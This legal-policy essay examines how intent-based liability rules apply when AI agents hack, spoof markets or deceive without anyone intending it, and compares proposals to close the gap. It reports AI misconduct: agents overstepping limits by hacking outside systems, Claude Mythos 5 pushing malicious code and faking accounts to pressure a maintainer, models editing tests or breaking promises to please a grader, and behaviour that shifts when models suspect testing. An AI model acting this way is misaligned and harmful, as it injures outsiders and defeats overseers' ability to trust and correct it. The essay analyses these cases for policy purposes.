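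This easier route carries a weaker penalty. California is asking for $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far larger if the court counted a violation for each person who read a misleading statement about safety. Bonta also wants repayment of what people and organisations lost and an order to stop the unlawful practices. The order could matter more to OpenAI than the money.

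A private suit filed in September similarly seeks a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. Its central claim is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

### Bills to change the mental element

Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to 葉, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and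 knew, *or should have known*, that its agent could hack.

The "should have known" test for developers is a large change because it is a negligence standard, and nothing in the current Act allows a conviction for negligence. After the disclosures of 2026, almost any developer of an advanced model would have reason to know that the model could hack, so a trial would be mostly about whether the precautions were reasonable. Murphy said that executives could go to prison, and many lawyers would object to imprisoning someone for carelessness alone.

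Other proposals leave the hacking offense as it is:

- The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would create security standards for agents, according to Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report certain incidents and keep forensic records, including the model itself, as the Office of Rep. Lieu explains.
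- The CLAIM Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would remove some of the obstacles to lawsuits by outsiders against AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
- Florida's attorney general wants criminal penalties for companies with "practical control" over an AI system that abets a crime, as WUSF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports.

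The duty to keep records would also help in fraud and spoofing cases if it covered them, because investigators could rerun the version of the agent that acted.

### The British test with Claude Mythos 5

The incident closest to fraud happened in a government test. LawAI lists the UK AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models for the British government, among the organisations that announced serious containment failures that summer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project in July and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

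Here the developer, Anthropic, was separate from the deployer, the institute, which ran the test with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Neither had asked for an attack on an outsider. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 resembles the American statute on this point. Its basic offense requires intent to gain access and knowledge that the access is unauthorized. For a more serious offense, recklessness about the damage is enough, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorized.

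The fake accounts were deceptive, but even a human who created them might not have committed fraud. The Fraud Act counts only gain or loss in money or other property, and the deception seems to have been aimed at getting the code accepted.

The institute then replayed the scenario with changed facts, as a prosecutor would want to do with a trading agent. Telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often described attacking as harmful. These results weaken the excuse that it attacked only because it thought the victim was fictional, which the vending-machine experiments could not rule out. Newer Claude models attacked less often but stated more often that they were being tested, so their better conduct may not carry over to real work.

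### How far the lesson extends to fraud and trading

The break-ins involved several developers and real victims, so they strengthen the case for negligence that the laboratory experiments already supported.

The break-ins do not show how often agents commit offenses unasked. California's figure of 80 incidents has no denominator, and the rate of lost control would be alarming if there were a thousand tests but low if there were ten million. The conditions were also unusual. OpenAI was measuring how well its model could hack, and the British institute had turned safeguards off, whereas a brokerage would normally trade shares using a released model with its safeguards on.

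The absence of charges is also weak evidence about how prosecutors would treat a trading firm. OpenAI gained nothing obvious from the attack on Hugging Face and announced it. A firm whose agent makes $28,000 a day by spoofing has a motive to leave it running, and a jury could consider that when deciding what its managers knew. Other traders might never notice that the agent had moved the price by a few cents, so the firm would be under less pressure to disclose anything. But knowledge would be easier to find at OpenAI, which built the model, ran the test and set the task, than in a trading case where those roles were split among a developer, a brokerage and a customer.

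For a trading firm, the agents' apparent motive matters more than the hacking itself. If METR is right, hundreds of agents broke the law to do better on a measure they were assigned, and a trading agent's measure is profit. That gives a manager reason to test the firm's own agent, although neither the break-ins nor the published experiments show how that agent behaves.

California's suit could produce more useful evidence if it survives OpenAI's objections. OpenAI would have to hand over records of what its staff knew after each loss of control, and a judge might have to decide how many earlier incidents make the next one foreseeable. A regulator could cite that decision in a civil case against a firm whose agents had spoofed before.

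## Whether gaps in intent rules reward worse-aligned systems

If a firm's liability depends on what its staff knew, the firm can lower its risk by making sure they know little. Some scholars and commentators argue that intent rules therefore favour badly aligned agents, meaning agents whose aims and conduct their principals and the public would not endorse. If an agent makes money for its firm by spoofing and nobody there intended it, the firm escapes any offense that requires intent, while a competitor that paid for a law-abiding agent is worse off.

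The argument combines several claims about what a firm might do: give its agent a broad goal and ask few questions, skip tests, keep few logs, replace traders with software, or train the software on profit alone. Firms do all these things for ordinary reasons such as cost, so finding a firm doing one of them does not show that the law encouraged it.

### Broad goals and few questions

A manager who tells an agent to maximise profit and never asks how may not know what methods it uses. In dice experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated more when they gave an AI vague goals, but they faced no legal risk, so the results cannot show that anyone chooses vagueness to avoid liability.

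A commenter on the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* imagined an extreme case in which an AI model hacks its operator's enemies, but only when it predicts that the operator will escape liability. People who have heard rumours about the model run it and carefully avoid learning more, so it spreads. Another commenter replied that such an operator would be negligent, perhaps criminally. That is probably right, but negligence is not enough to establish fraud or spoofing.

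The main legal limit on careful ignorance is wilful blindness, and *Global-Tech v. SEB* shows how narrow that limit is. Pentalpha copied a rival's deep fryer but said it did not know about the patent until April 1998, when a customer told it about a lawsuit. An appeals court upheld the verdict against Pentalpha because it had "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that a patent existed. The Supreme Court rejected that test, partly because mere indifference to the risk was enough to meet it.

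Pentalpha still lost, because it had hidden the copying from the lawyer checking for patents. According to the law firm Finnegan's summary of the decision, the Court could see no motive for hiding it except plausible deniability. A manager who gives a broad order and asks no questions has hidden nothing, and so looks merely indifferent.

### Whether to test: a worked example

Another commenter on the forum post objected that making companies liable only for negligence could discourage them from producing evidence of their models' risks, because a company that had the evidence and deployed the model anyway would look negligent. The objection is stronger against rules that require knowledge. Courts in product liability cases have long accepted manufacturers' internal safety reports as proof of what the manufacturers knew or could foresee, as Mukherjee and Chang point out, and a test report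 on an AI agent would be the same kind of document.

The figures in this illustration are invented. A firm is about to deploy a trading agent that has a 20% chance of breaking the law. If it does, there is a 50% chance that a regulator will catch it, and the penalty is $40 million. For $1 million, the firm can test the agent and fix whatever it finds, which removes the risk. Without testing, the expected penalty (the average over many such firms) is:

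0.20 × 0.50 × $40 million = $4 million

| Rule | Expected cost without testing | Cost of testing and fixing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $4 million | $1 million | Test |
| Liability only with knowledge | $0 | $1 million | Do not test |
| The same, but courts find wilful blindness in one case in ten | $0.4 million | $1 million | Do not test |
| Negligence, with the same penalty | $4 million | $1 million | Test |

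Strict liability makes testing worth $3 million to the firm. Under a rule that requires knowledge, a firm that does not test pays nothing, because nobody there knew the agent would break the law. But a firm that deployed an agent after a test showed it was certain to break the law would face an expected penalty of $20 million. The knowledge rule therefore gives firms a strong reason to fix any problems they find, but no reason to test for them.

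Wilful blindness would change the firm's decision only if courts found it in more than a quarter of the cases that regulators bring. That is unlikely on these facts, because *Global-Tech* requires a belief that the wrongdoing is highly probable, and a manager who puts the risk at 20% does not believe that. The firm could refuse to test just to stay ignorant and still not be wilfully blind. If the firm ran ten such agents with independent risks, the chance that at least one would break the law would be about 89%. A court would then have to decide whether suspecting the group counts as suspecting the particular agent that spoofed.

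Recklessness fits the example better, since a 20% risk could well be "substantial". Perrier argues that failing to run even minimal checks on an AI system would be evidence of a gross deviation from proper standards. But recklessness also requires awareness of the risk, so it could cover a manager who had seen the 20% estimate but not one who had never thought about the risk. Recklessness is also not enough to violate the US spoofing ban, which requires an intent to cancel.

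### Why negligence may not be enough

Negligence does not depend on what the firm knew, so it seems to solve the problem if a negligent firm pays the full $40 million, as the table assumes. In a civil suit, however, the firm would usually pay for the harm it caused.

Krook mentions a disputed formula under which conduct is negligent if P × L > B. In its usual version, P is the probability of harm, L is the loss, and B is the cost of preventing it. Suppose the agent's spoofing has a 20% chance of happening and would cost other traders $8 million. P × L is then $1.6 million, more than the $1 million cost of testing, so a firm that does not test is negligent. But the victims can sue only if someone catches the agent, which happens half the time. The expected damages are therefore $800,000, and the firm expects to save $200,000 by not testing. Triple damages, which some civil statutes allow,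 would raise the expected damages to $2.4 million and make testing worthwhile.

The commenter's objection about evidence matters more when a firm can only partly fix a problem it finds than when it can fix it fully, because a report of a solved problem does the firm little harm. If the agent still had a 10% chance of breaking the law after a partial fix, the firm's own report would show that it knew of this risk when it deployed the agent. A competitor that had never tested its agent could argue that no accepted standard required testing.

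Such standards are still developing. Ryan Calo, a law professor, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that negligence law can still push companies towards stronger testing, as it has in computer security. Krook sees a baseline already forming around red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), risk analysis and outside audits. As that baseline becomes more established, companies will find it harder to excuse a failure to check their systems.

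None of this shows that a firm has skipped tests for legal reasons. The best evidence would be in confidential conversations with lawyers, so the lack of a public example proves little. The public evidence from AI developers suggests the opposite. OpenAI tested its model's hacking ability and announced the break-in that followed, though a trading firm would be under less pressure to do the same.

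### Keeping fewer records of the agent's reasoning

A firm could also delete its agent's written reasoning after a day, or set up the agent to write none. Federal law makes it a crime to destroy records to obstruct an investigation, but a firm whose agent never wrote down its reasoning has no such records to destroy. European rules require firms that use high-frequency trading algorithms to keep a time-ordered record of every order, including cancellations. Those records would show what the agent did but not any reasons it had written down.

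Missing logs would not always protect the firm. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Axios that if a self-driving car ran a red light, a court could infer fault from the circumstances without examining the software. A court could likewise infer fault from thousands of cancelled orders. If the agent had cancelled them for an honest reason, the firm might then need the missing logs to show it. But Lior's example concerns fault in general, and running a red light does not show that anyone intended to do so. Missing logs would therefore hinder a prosecutor who must prove intent more than a victim suing for negligence.

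Firms plausibly have an incentive to keep fewer logs, but this argument only shows what they could do. They also delete logs because storage costs money and the logs may contain customers' private information, so the legal motive is hard to separate from the others.

### Replacing employees with systems that cannot be guilty

Diamantis predicted on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that automation would "increasingly immunize corporations from most civil and criminal liability", because the law equates a company's misconduct with its employees' misconduct.

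This could favour the worse of two options. Suppose the illustration is changed so that a human trader has a 5% chance of spoofing and the AI agent a 20% chance, with the same 50% chance of detection and the same penalty. If the human spoofs intentionally, American law attributes the crime to the firm, whose expected penalty is $1 million. If the agent spoofs and nobody knew, the expected penalty is zero. The firm therefore saves $1 million in expected penalties by choosing the agent, although it is four times as likely to spoof. Under strict liability, the agent's expected penalty would be $3 million higher than the human's.

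Diamantis has given different accounts of the evidence that firms act on this incentive. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis 2022) states that some corporations have discovered the loophole and are "rapidly automating business functions to limit their own liability risk". A year earlier, in *Mihailis Diamantis on the Disappearing Victims of Corporate Crime*, Corporate Crime Reporter asked him whether companies see AI as a way around liability. He replied that he was not aware of any corporate memo proposing to use algorithms instead of employees to avoid prosecution, but added that corporations do use algorithms to avoid liability.

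He compared this with firms that reclassify employees as independent contractors, which saves them the cost of benefits and also limits their liability. Similarly, a firm that replaces its traders to save on salaries also gets the legal advantage, whether or not anyone planned it.

His main real-world example of a gap was the fatal Uber crash in Arizona, where the prosecutor reportedly found no employee with the state of mind that manslaughter requires. The case suggests that automation can protect a company from prosecution, but it doesn't suggest that Uber automated for that reason.

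### Training on profit with no cost for illegal methods

The trading agent that makes $28,000 a day by spoofing would earn about $7 million over a year of 250 trading days. A firm that penalizes spoofing when it trains the agent gives up that money. Under a rule that requires knowledge, a firm that leaves the penalty out can keep the money until somebody notices the spoofing.

Researchers can test whether such training makes a model more willing to break rules. To do so, they must distinguish a model that does what its developers want from one that does whatever its grader, the automated process that scores its work, rewards. This is difficult because the two behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed.

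The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For each version, one copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and another copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking that promise.

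| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

By the late stage, the model's honesty depended mainly on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The researchers also tested neutral coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As training progressed, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users and OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict did not involve the grader, their behaviour changed much less.

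They then tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks with a flawed scoring system. Both models had learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On one measure of siding with the grader, the first rose from 33 to 86 percentage points compared with its original version, and the second from 2 to 15.

For a trading agent, the grader is the profit calculation. If the results carry over, an agent trained longer on profit alone would tend to obey the law only where breaking it reduced its score. The 9% figure is more encouraging, because the late version broke fewer promises than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded. That fits Byrd's simulation, in which a trading program stopped spoofing once a detector lowered its reward. A firm that trains its agent with such a detector can expect less of the misconduct the detector catches, but has less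 reason to be confident about the misconduct it misses.

The evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and none of the tests involved a market. Training on the invented documents may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not intend, though they checked several alternative explanations and found that none adequately explained the results. The experiment supports the claim that this kind of training can worsen alignment. It is not evidence that intent rules cause firms to train this way, because training on scores also makes models more capable, which gives firms a separate reason to use it.

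### What discourages firms from using the gap

The illustration leaves out several costs of a lawbreaking agent, most obviously civil suits. One critic in the forum discussion repeatedly asked for a case where new criminal liability would deter a company but existing remedies would not, and found none of the answers convincing. The critic expected a victim's lawsuit to deter more than an uncertain prosecution.

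This is persuasive for a break-in, where the victim knows about the damage and can often identify the source, but less so for spoofing, where thousands of traders may each lose a few cents a share and never find out. Axios notes that an EU directive taking effect in December 2026 will make it easier to seek compensation for defective AI software, but the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, not a trader's loss from selling shares too cheaply.

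Reputational penalties also depend on detection. A brokerage known for using agents that lie would lose customers, and exchanges might refuse its orders, but only after someone traced the lies to it.

Regulators can remove the choice by requiring tests. EU rules already require investment firms to test trading algorithms before using them, including for unintended behaviour and contributions to disorderly trading. A firm covered by those rules cannot lawfully save the $1 million. The protection is weaker when an ordinary customer connects an agent to a brokerage account.

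Records can also clear a firm. Krook thinks that developers who follow accepted testing standards would have a defence to a charge of recklessness. In the illustration, four tests in five would show no problem, and the firm would then have proof of its care if honest cancellations later looked like spoofing. Krook also warns against accepting that developers can accurately predict their products' benefits but cannot predict harm. That criticism would apply to a firm that had tested thoroughly for profitability but not at all for legality.

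For a large, closely regulated bank, these pressures probably outweigh the incentive to stay ignorant. They are much weaker for a small firm that few people watch and that would go bankrupt before paying $40 million.

### Illinois SB 3444

Legislators could widen the gap by protecting companies from the civil suits that partly fill it. The best-known attempt is Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. It would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. Part of the definition describes an intent gap almost exactly, covering conduct by a model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or negligence if a human had committed it.

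An Anthropic official opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026). The protection is narrower than that, because it would apply only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a summary of its test results. OpenAI supported the bill, saying that such approaches reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026).

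The bill would still have removed liability for negligence, which gives a firm a reason to test even when it knows of no danger. The exemption would have covered only the largest harms, so a careless developer might owe damages for injuring 99 people but nothing for injuring 100. Developers would have had to test their systems to qualify, but the bill set no minimum standard for the tests. A published result that revealed a serious danger could help to prove recklessness, so developers would have faced the least legal risk from tests that found little.

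The bill would have protected only developers, so a trading firm that rents a model would have gained nothing from it. The bill stalled after the Senate extended the committee deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

Illinois enacted a different bill in July. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that the law requires developers of frontier models to explain publicly how they follow safety standards and respond to incidents. *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that the law also requires outside safety audits and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. An outside auditor makes it harder for a developer to deliberately remain ignorant.

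### The intent standard in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* sets an intent standard for AI developers and deployers. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), which describes the law's future as uncertain because the Trump administration wants to avoid a patchwork of state rules. The Act forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage crime, self-harm or harm to others. It also bans systems built with intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a discriminatory effect is not enough to prove that intent. For violations of constitutional rights, the state must prove that the violation was the developer's or deployer's "sole intent", so a company could argue that it also intended to make money.

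The Act does not create a new defence to fraud, spoofing or price-fixing, so it leaves the gap in those offenses unchanged. It also does not replace the state's older consumer protection law. According to Best Lawyers' advice to attorneys, that law requires less proof and can still apply to a company that has complied with the Act.

The Act's penalties would do little to encourage testing. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and he or she must first give the company 60 days to correct the violation. A company that corrects it and documents the correction pays nothing. The maximum penalty for a single violation that cannot be corrected is $200,000. With the probabilities in the illustration, the expected penalty is $20,000, far below the $1 million cost of testing, although daily fines for continuing violations could raise that amount.

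One provision of the Act, however, bars courts from holding a company liable if the company discovers the violation through testing, including red-teaming. Firms therefore have less reason to fear what a test will show. But the provision does not expressly require them to fix what they find. Read literally, it would protect a company that kept running an agent after a test showed that the agent was encouraging customers to commit crimes. A judge could reject that reading, because the Act also requires courts to interpret it broadly to protect people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks".

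## Proposals to close the gap, compared

The testing provision in Texas protects firms that look for problems, but it doesn't make anyone answerable when a trading agent spoofs and nobody at the firm meant it to. Scholars and legislators have proposed several ways to make someone answerable. Some would change what a prosecutor or victim has to prove, and others would change how companies build the agent. Each proposal can be tested on two things the trading agent did: it placed the fake sell orders that moved the share price, and it falsely told the fund that the firm had no more shares to sell.

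### Reasonable care instead of intent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that rules about intention could shield people who use AI from liability, because AI programs have no intentions. They would borrow two rules from existing law, a presumption that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions and a duty of reasonable care. The people who design, maintain and use an AI program would be liable for acting unreasonably, even where a human would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly.

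The presumption works badly for the trading agent. Anyone can foresee that offering 30,000 shares will lower the price, so a court would presume that the agent intended the fall. But the spoofing ban is about intent to cancel, and an honest market-maker also foresees cancelling most of its offers, so the presumption would make the market-maker a spoofer. The fund's loss from the message was foreseeable, but fraud also requires knowledge that the statement was false, which a presumption about consequences does not establish.

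The duty of care avoids both difficulties. A court would consider whether the firm had tested the agent and blocked orders that looked like spoofing. Ayres and Balkin similarly suggest that an AI company accused of copyright infringement could claim fair use if it had taken reasonable steps, such as filtering out near-copies, even if some got through.

In December 2023, Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner proposed a bill that would have replaced scienter in securities law with strict liability unless the person "took reasonable steps" to prevent the violation. Congress did not pass it. Under the bill, the SEC could have won a case against a trading firm that never tested its agent, even if it could not show that anyone knew about the agent's orders. The exception for reasonable steps makes this standard closer to negligence than to strict liability.

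The main objection is about liberty. Ayres and Balkin argue that the law examines people's actual states of mind largely to keep them from becoming too afraid to act. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court required prosecutors of online threats to show that the speaker understood the messages could be frightening, because otherwise people might censor themselves. Software does not censor itself, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same protection. But the defendant would still be a firm or an engineer, who might abandon useful work for fear of a fraud conviction.

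Ayres and Balkin's best reply is that nobody should get "a reduced duty of care by substituting an AI agent for a human agent". This argument is persuasive for fines and damages but much less so for prison, because an engineer who tested too little has not chosen to deceive anyone. The two applications they work through, defamation and copyright, also mainly concern civil claims.

### Strict liability in civil law

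Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, would not require victims to prove carelessness either. In Slabe's summary, Weil puts developing the most advanced AI in the same class of dangerous activity as keeping wild animals, so developers would pay for the harm their systems caused, however careful they had been. The fund would only need to show that the agent's message had caused its loss.

The comparison with wild animals fits trading losses poorly, because this kind of strict liability traditionally covers physical harm. *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, cites the general American rule that nobody has a duty to avoid accidentally causing others purely financial loss. One exception, for some careless misstatements, might help the fund. The traders who sold too cheaply because of the fake orders would have more trouble recovering their losses. The paper suggests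 that the law could extend developers' liability for negligence to financial losses if their agents acted unlawfully, and legislators could write the same extension into a strict liability rule.

Slabe notes that strict liability usually applies to activities with narrow benefits, such as transporting nuclear waste, so society loses little if it discourages some of them. AI has many uses, and a rule that holds companies liable even when they are careful could discourage good uses. Supporters of strict liability can answer that a company whose product does more good than harm can afford to pay for the harm, but this is true only if the company collects most of the benefit. A laboratory that sells a tool for medical research may not collect that much, but a trading firm keeps its agent's profits. The objection is therefore weak for trading, where intent rules work worst.

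But Weil's rule would make the developer pay for harm caused by a goal that the trading firm set, unless their contract shifted the cost back to the firm. A small firm or developer might also go bankrupt before paying. A commenter on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* suggests compulsory insurance, as for cars. An insurer would also have a reason to ask for test results before setting a price.

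### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe supports civil claims but thinks they are not enough, because damages move money between two parties without condemning what happened. A criminal court can also order a company to withdraw a model or put its compliance program under supervision. He therefore proposes a new corporate offense. A prosecutor would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a statutory threshold and that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include internal use, so the offense could cover agents that escape during a test.

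The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. The prosecution would not have to prove anyone's state of mind. Slabe calls this a negligence offense in substance, with the burden of persuasion reversed. Unlike Britain's section 199, on which he modelled it, the offense would not require proof that any person had committed fraud.

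A trading firm that developed and deployed its own agent would have to show the court its test results, its limits on orders and its response to alerts. A firm that rented a model would be exempt because it deployed the agent without developing it. Legislators could cover both firms by changing "and" to "or", so that the rule applied to any firm that developed or deployed an agent.

The offense's reliance on harm is harder to fix. Slabe prefers it because prosecutors would not have to fit an AI system's behaviour to the elements of an existing crime. That makes sense for an attack on a hospital network, which is plainly harmful. In a market, the offense would have the same problem as Gina-Gail Fletcher's harm-based securities rule. Honest trades also cost other people money, so the statute would have to specify which losses count.

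American precedent partly supports Slabe's proposed offense. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a company warehouse. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he took part or knew, though an officer who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defense. But Park's fine was $250, and Slabe notes that the Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offenses with modest penalties. He also cites the federal crime of failing to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program, to which TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024. Unlike his proposed offense, that crime requires a *willful* failure.

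The forum post makes the best argument against any precautions defence. It argues that companies reduce harm most when they are responsible regardless of fault, since otherwise they invest in "bureaucratic processes that render them blameless". For example, a trading firm might commission a thick compliance manual and change nothing about how it trains its agent. Slabe answers that a prosecution would test the safeguards in public, and the company would have to persuade the court that they were real. He adds that convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction expresses. He is right about convictions, but the firm's care does not compensate the people who lost money, so his offense needs a civil claim beside it.

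### Treating the agent as if it were human

The forum post's own proposal would make whoever deploys an AI model liable as if they had taken the model's actions themselves. If the offense required intent, a court would decide whether the AI had acted with that intent, "even if no-one at the company did so". A jury could convict the firm of spoofing if it found that the trading agent had placed its orders intending to cancel them, whether or not a manager had read the log.

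Diamantis's post would reach much the same result for companies, but it also covers individuals. Whoever runs a model would be responsible for its actions, including someone who runs an open model such as DeepSeek on a home computer. If a trading firm rents a model that the developer runs, the developer would apparently be responsible for the spoofing. That is a poor result when the firm chose the goal and kept the profits.

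One commenter objects that a dog's owner should pay the medical bills if the dog bites someone, but that treating the owner as having intentionally bitten the victim would be "frankly deranged." The post's author replies that an AI agent is more like an employee than a dog, and that companies can already be guilty of their employees' crimes. Another commenter points out that prosecutors rarely charge a company over a single crime by a junior employee, though they may charge the employee. The author expects prosecutors to act when misconduct becomes a regular pattern. An agent that spoofs 200 times a day would qualify, but one false message to a fund probably would not.

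The proposal is hardest to defend for individuals. A company convicted on this basis would pay a fine, but a private investor could go to prison for orders that nobody had asked the agent to place. A commenter predicts that individuals would set up companies solely to avoid this risk. The author is willing to be more lenient with individuals, and limiting the rule to companies would lose little.

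New York legislators have used similar wording for a different purpose. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that an earlier version of the state's RAISE Act barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm included large-scale harm from a model that did something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a human did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an overhauled version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York General Business Law's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) lists 1 January 2027 as its effective date.

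The enacted text, the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, names particular crimes, but only to help define "catastrophic risk". The definition covers unsupervised conduct by a model that is a cyberattack or that, "if the conduct had been committed by a human", would be murder, assault, extortion or theft, including theft by false pretense. It also requires a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Large developers must publish how they manage such risks and report serious incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first breach of those duties and up to $3 million for later ones.

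The Act does not make anyone guilty of the crime that the model would have committed. Spoofing is not on the list, and the message to the fund could count as theft by false pretense only in a disaster that caused a billion dollars in damage. The Act also lets a large developer argue that another person or "factor" was responsible for the harm.

The wording would also cause a problem if legislators copied it into a liability rule. Theft requires intent, and the Act does not specify what the imagined human intended. A court that assumed the human intended to steal could treat an innocent mistake by the model as theft, while a court that did not assume this would still have to establish the model's intent some other way. A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, has the same problem. It would make developers of certain models strictly liable for injuries to outsiders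 if the same conduct by "an adult human of sound mind" would satisfy the elements of negligence, an intentional tort or a crime.

### Barring the excuse that the AI acted alone

California has taken a smaller step with AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The law, *California Civil Code section 1714.46*, applies to civil suits against anyone who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm. It bars defendants from asserting as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

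Suppose the fund sues the trading firm in California for deceit. AB 316 bars the firm from arguing that it is not liable because the agent sent the message on its own. The firm may still argue that nobody there knew the message was false or was indifferent to whether it was true. AB 316 does not affect that argument, because it denies that the fund has proved an element of deceit. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, confirms that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, wrote that it would not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove.

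The law could matter more in a negligence case. Without it, a firm that had tested its agent carelessly might claim that the agent's independent decision, not the poor testing, caused the loss. Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would also exclude relevant evidence about causation and foreseeability. The enacted text expressly allows such evidence, so the firm could still try to show that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem. Judges will have to distinguish that argument from the barred claim that the agent's independent decision caused the loss.

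Critics could fairly call AB 316 unnecessary, since the committee knew of no defendant who had used the excuse successfully, and its best example, Air Canada, lost. Supporters replied that consumers should not have to wait decades for courts to settle the point.

Utah's rule is similar but narrower. Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the fact that generative AI made the statement or performed the act is not a defence to a violation of the state's consumer protection statutes. The definition of generative AI covers systems designed to simulate conversation with consumers, so the rule would not apply to the trading agent's orders.

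The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), which introduced the rule against blaming the AI, also reprinted the state's list of deceptive practices. The list includes promoting a pyramid scheme, but only if the supplier does it "knowingly or intentionally". In Krook's example, a user who asked an agent for lots of money could not blame the agent for the resulting pyramid scheme, but the state would still have to prove that the user knew about it.

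The same 2024 law added a criminal provision to the Utah Code, *Commission of offense with aid of generative artificial intelligence* (2024). A person may be guilty if they commit an offense with the AI's help, or if they intentionally prompt "or otherwise" cause the AI to commit it. The provision uses the same definition of AI, so it would also miss the trading agent's orders. It clearly covers someone who orders a chatbot to defraud customers, but existing law already does. It is less clear whether "intentionally" also applies to "otherwise" causing an offense. If it does not, a firm might seem to be guilty of causing an offense by accident. But the agent must still "commit the offense", and Utah has not explained how software could have the intent that an offense requires.

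### Agents that refuse to break the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose changing the agent itself. They use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that serve their principals loyally and obey the law only when doing so helps those principals, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid a search. A henchman might conceal its crimes from its principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. Some customers would want such agents, because each legal constraint makes an agent less useful to someone who doesn't care about the law.

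A law-following agent would refuse to break the law even if its principal ordered or rewarded it. To create such agents, O'Keefe and colleagues would impose legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. Critics say that only people can have duties and that an agent is a tool. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that we blame the stabber and not the knife, but if a knife could perceive a coming murder and retract its blade, requiring it to do so would be reasonable.

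Humans would have duties too. The law could require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, make deployers strictly liable if their agents break it, or penalize people who knowingly use an agent that would break the law for them. O'Keefe and colleagues would require agents to pass an evaluation before deployment in high-stakes settings, especially government. They are more hesitant about requiring licenses for private agents, because this could restrict innovation and personal liberty.

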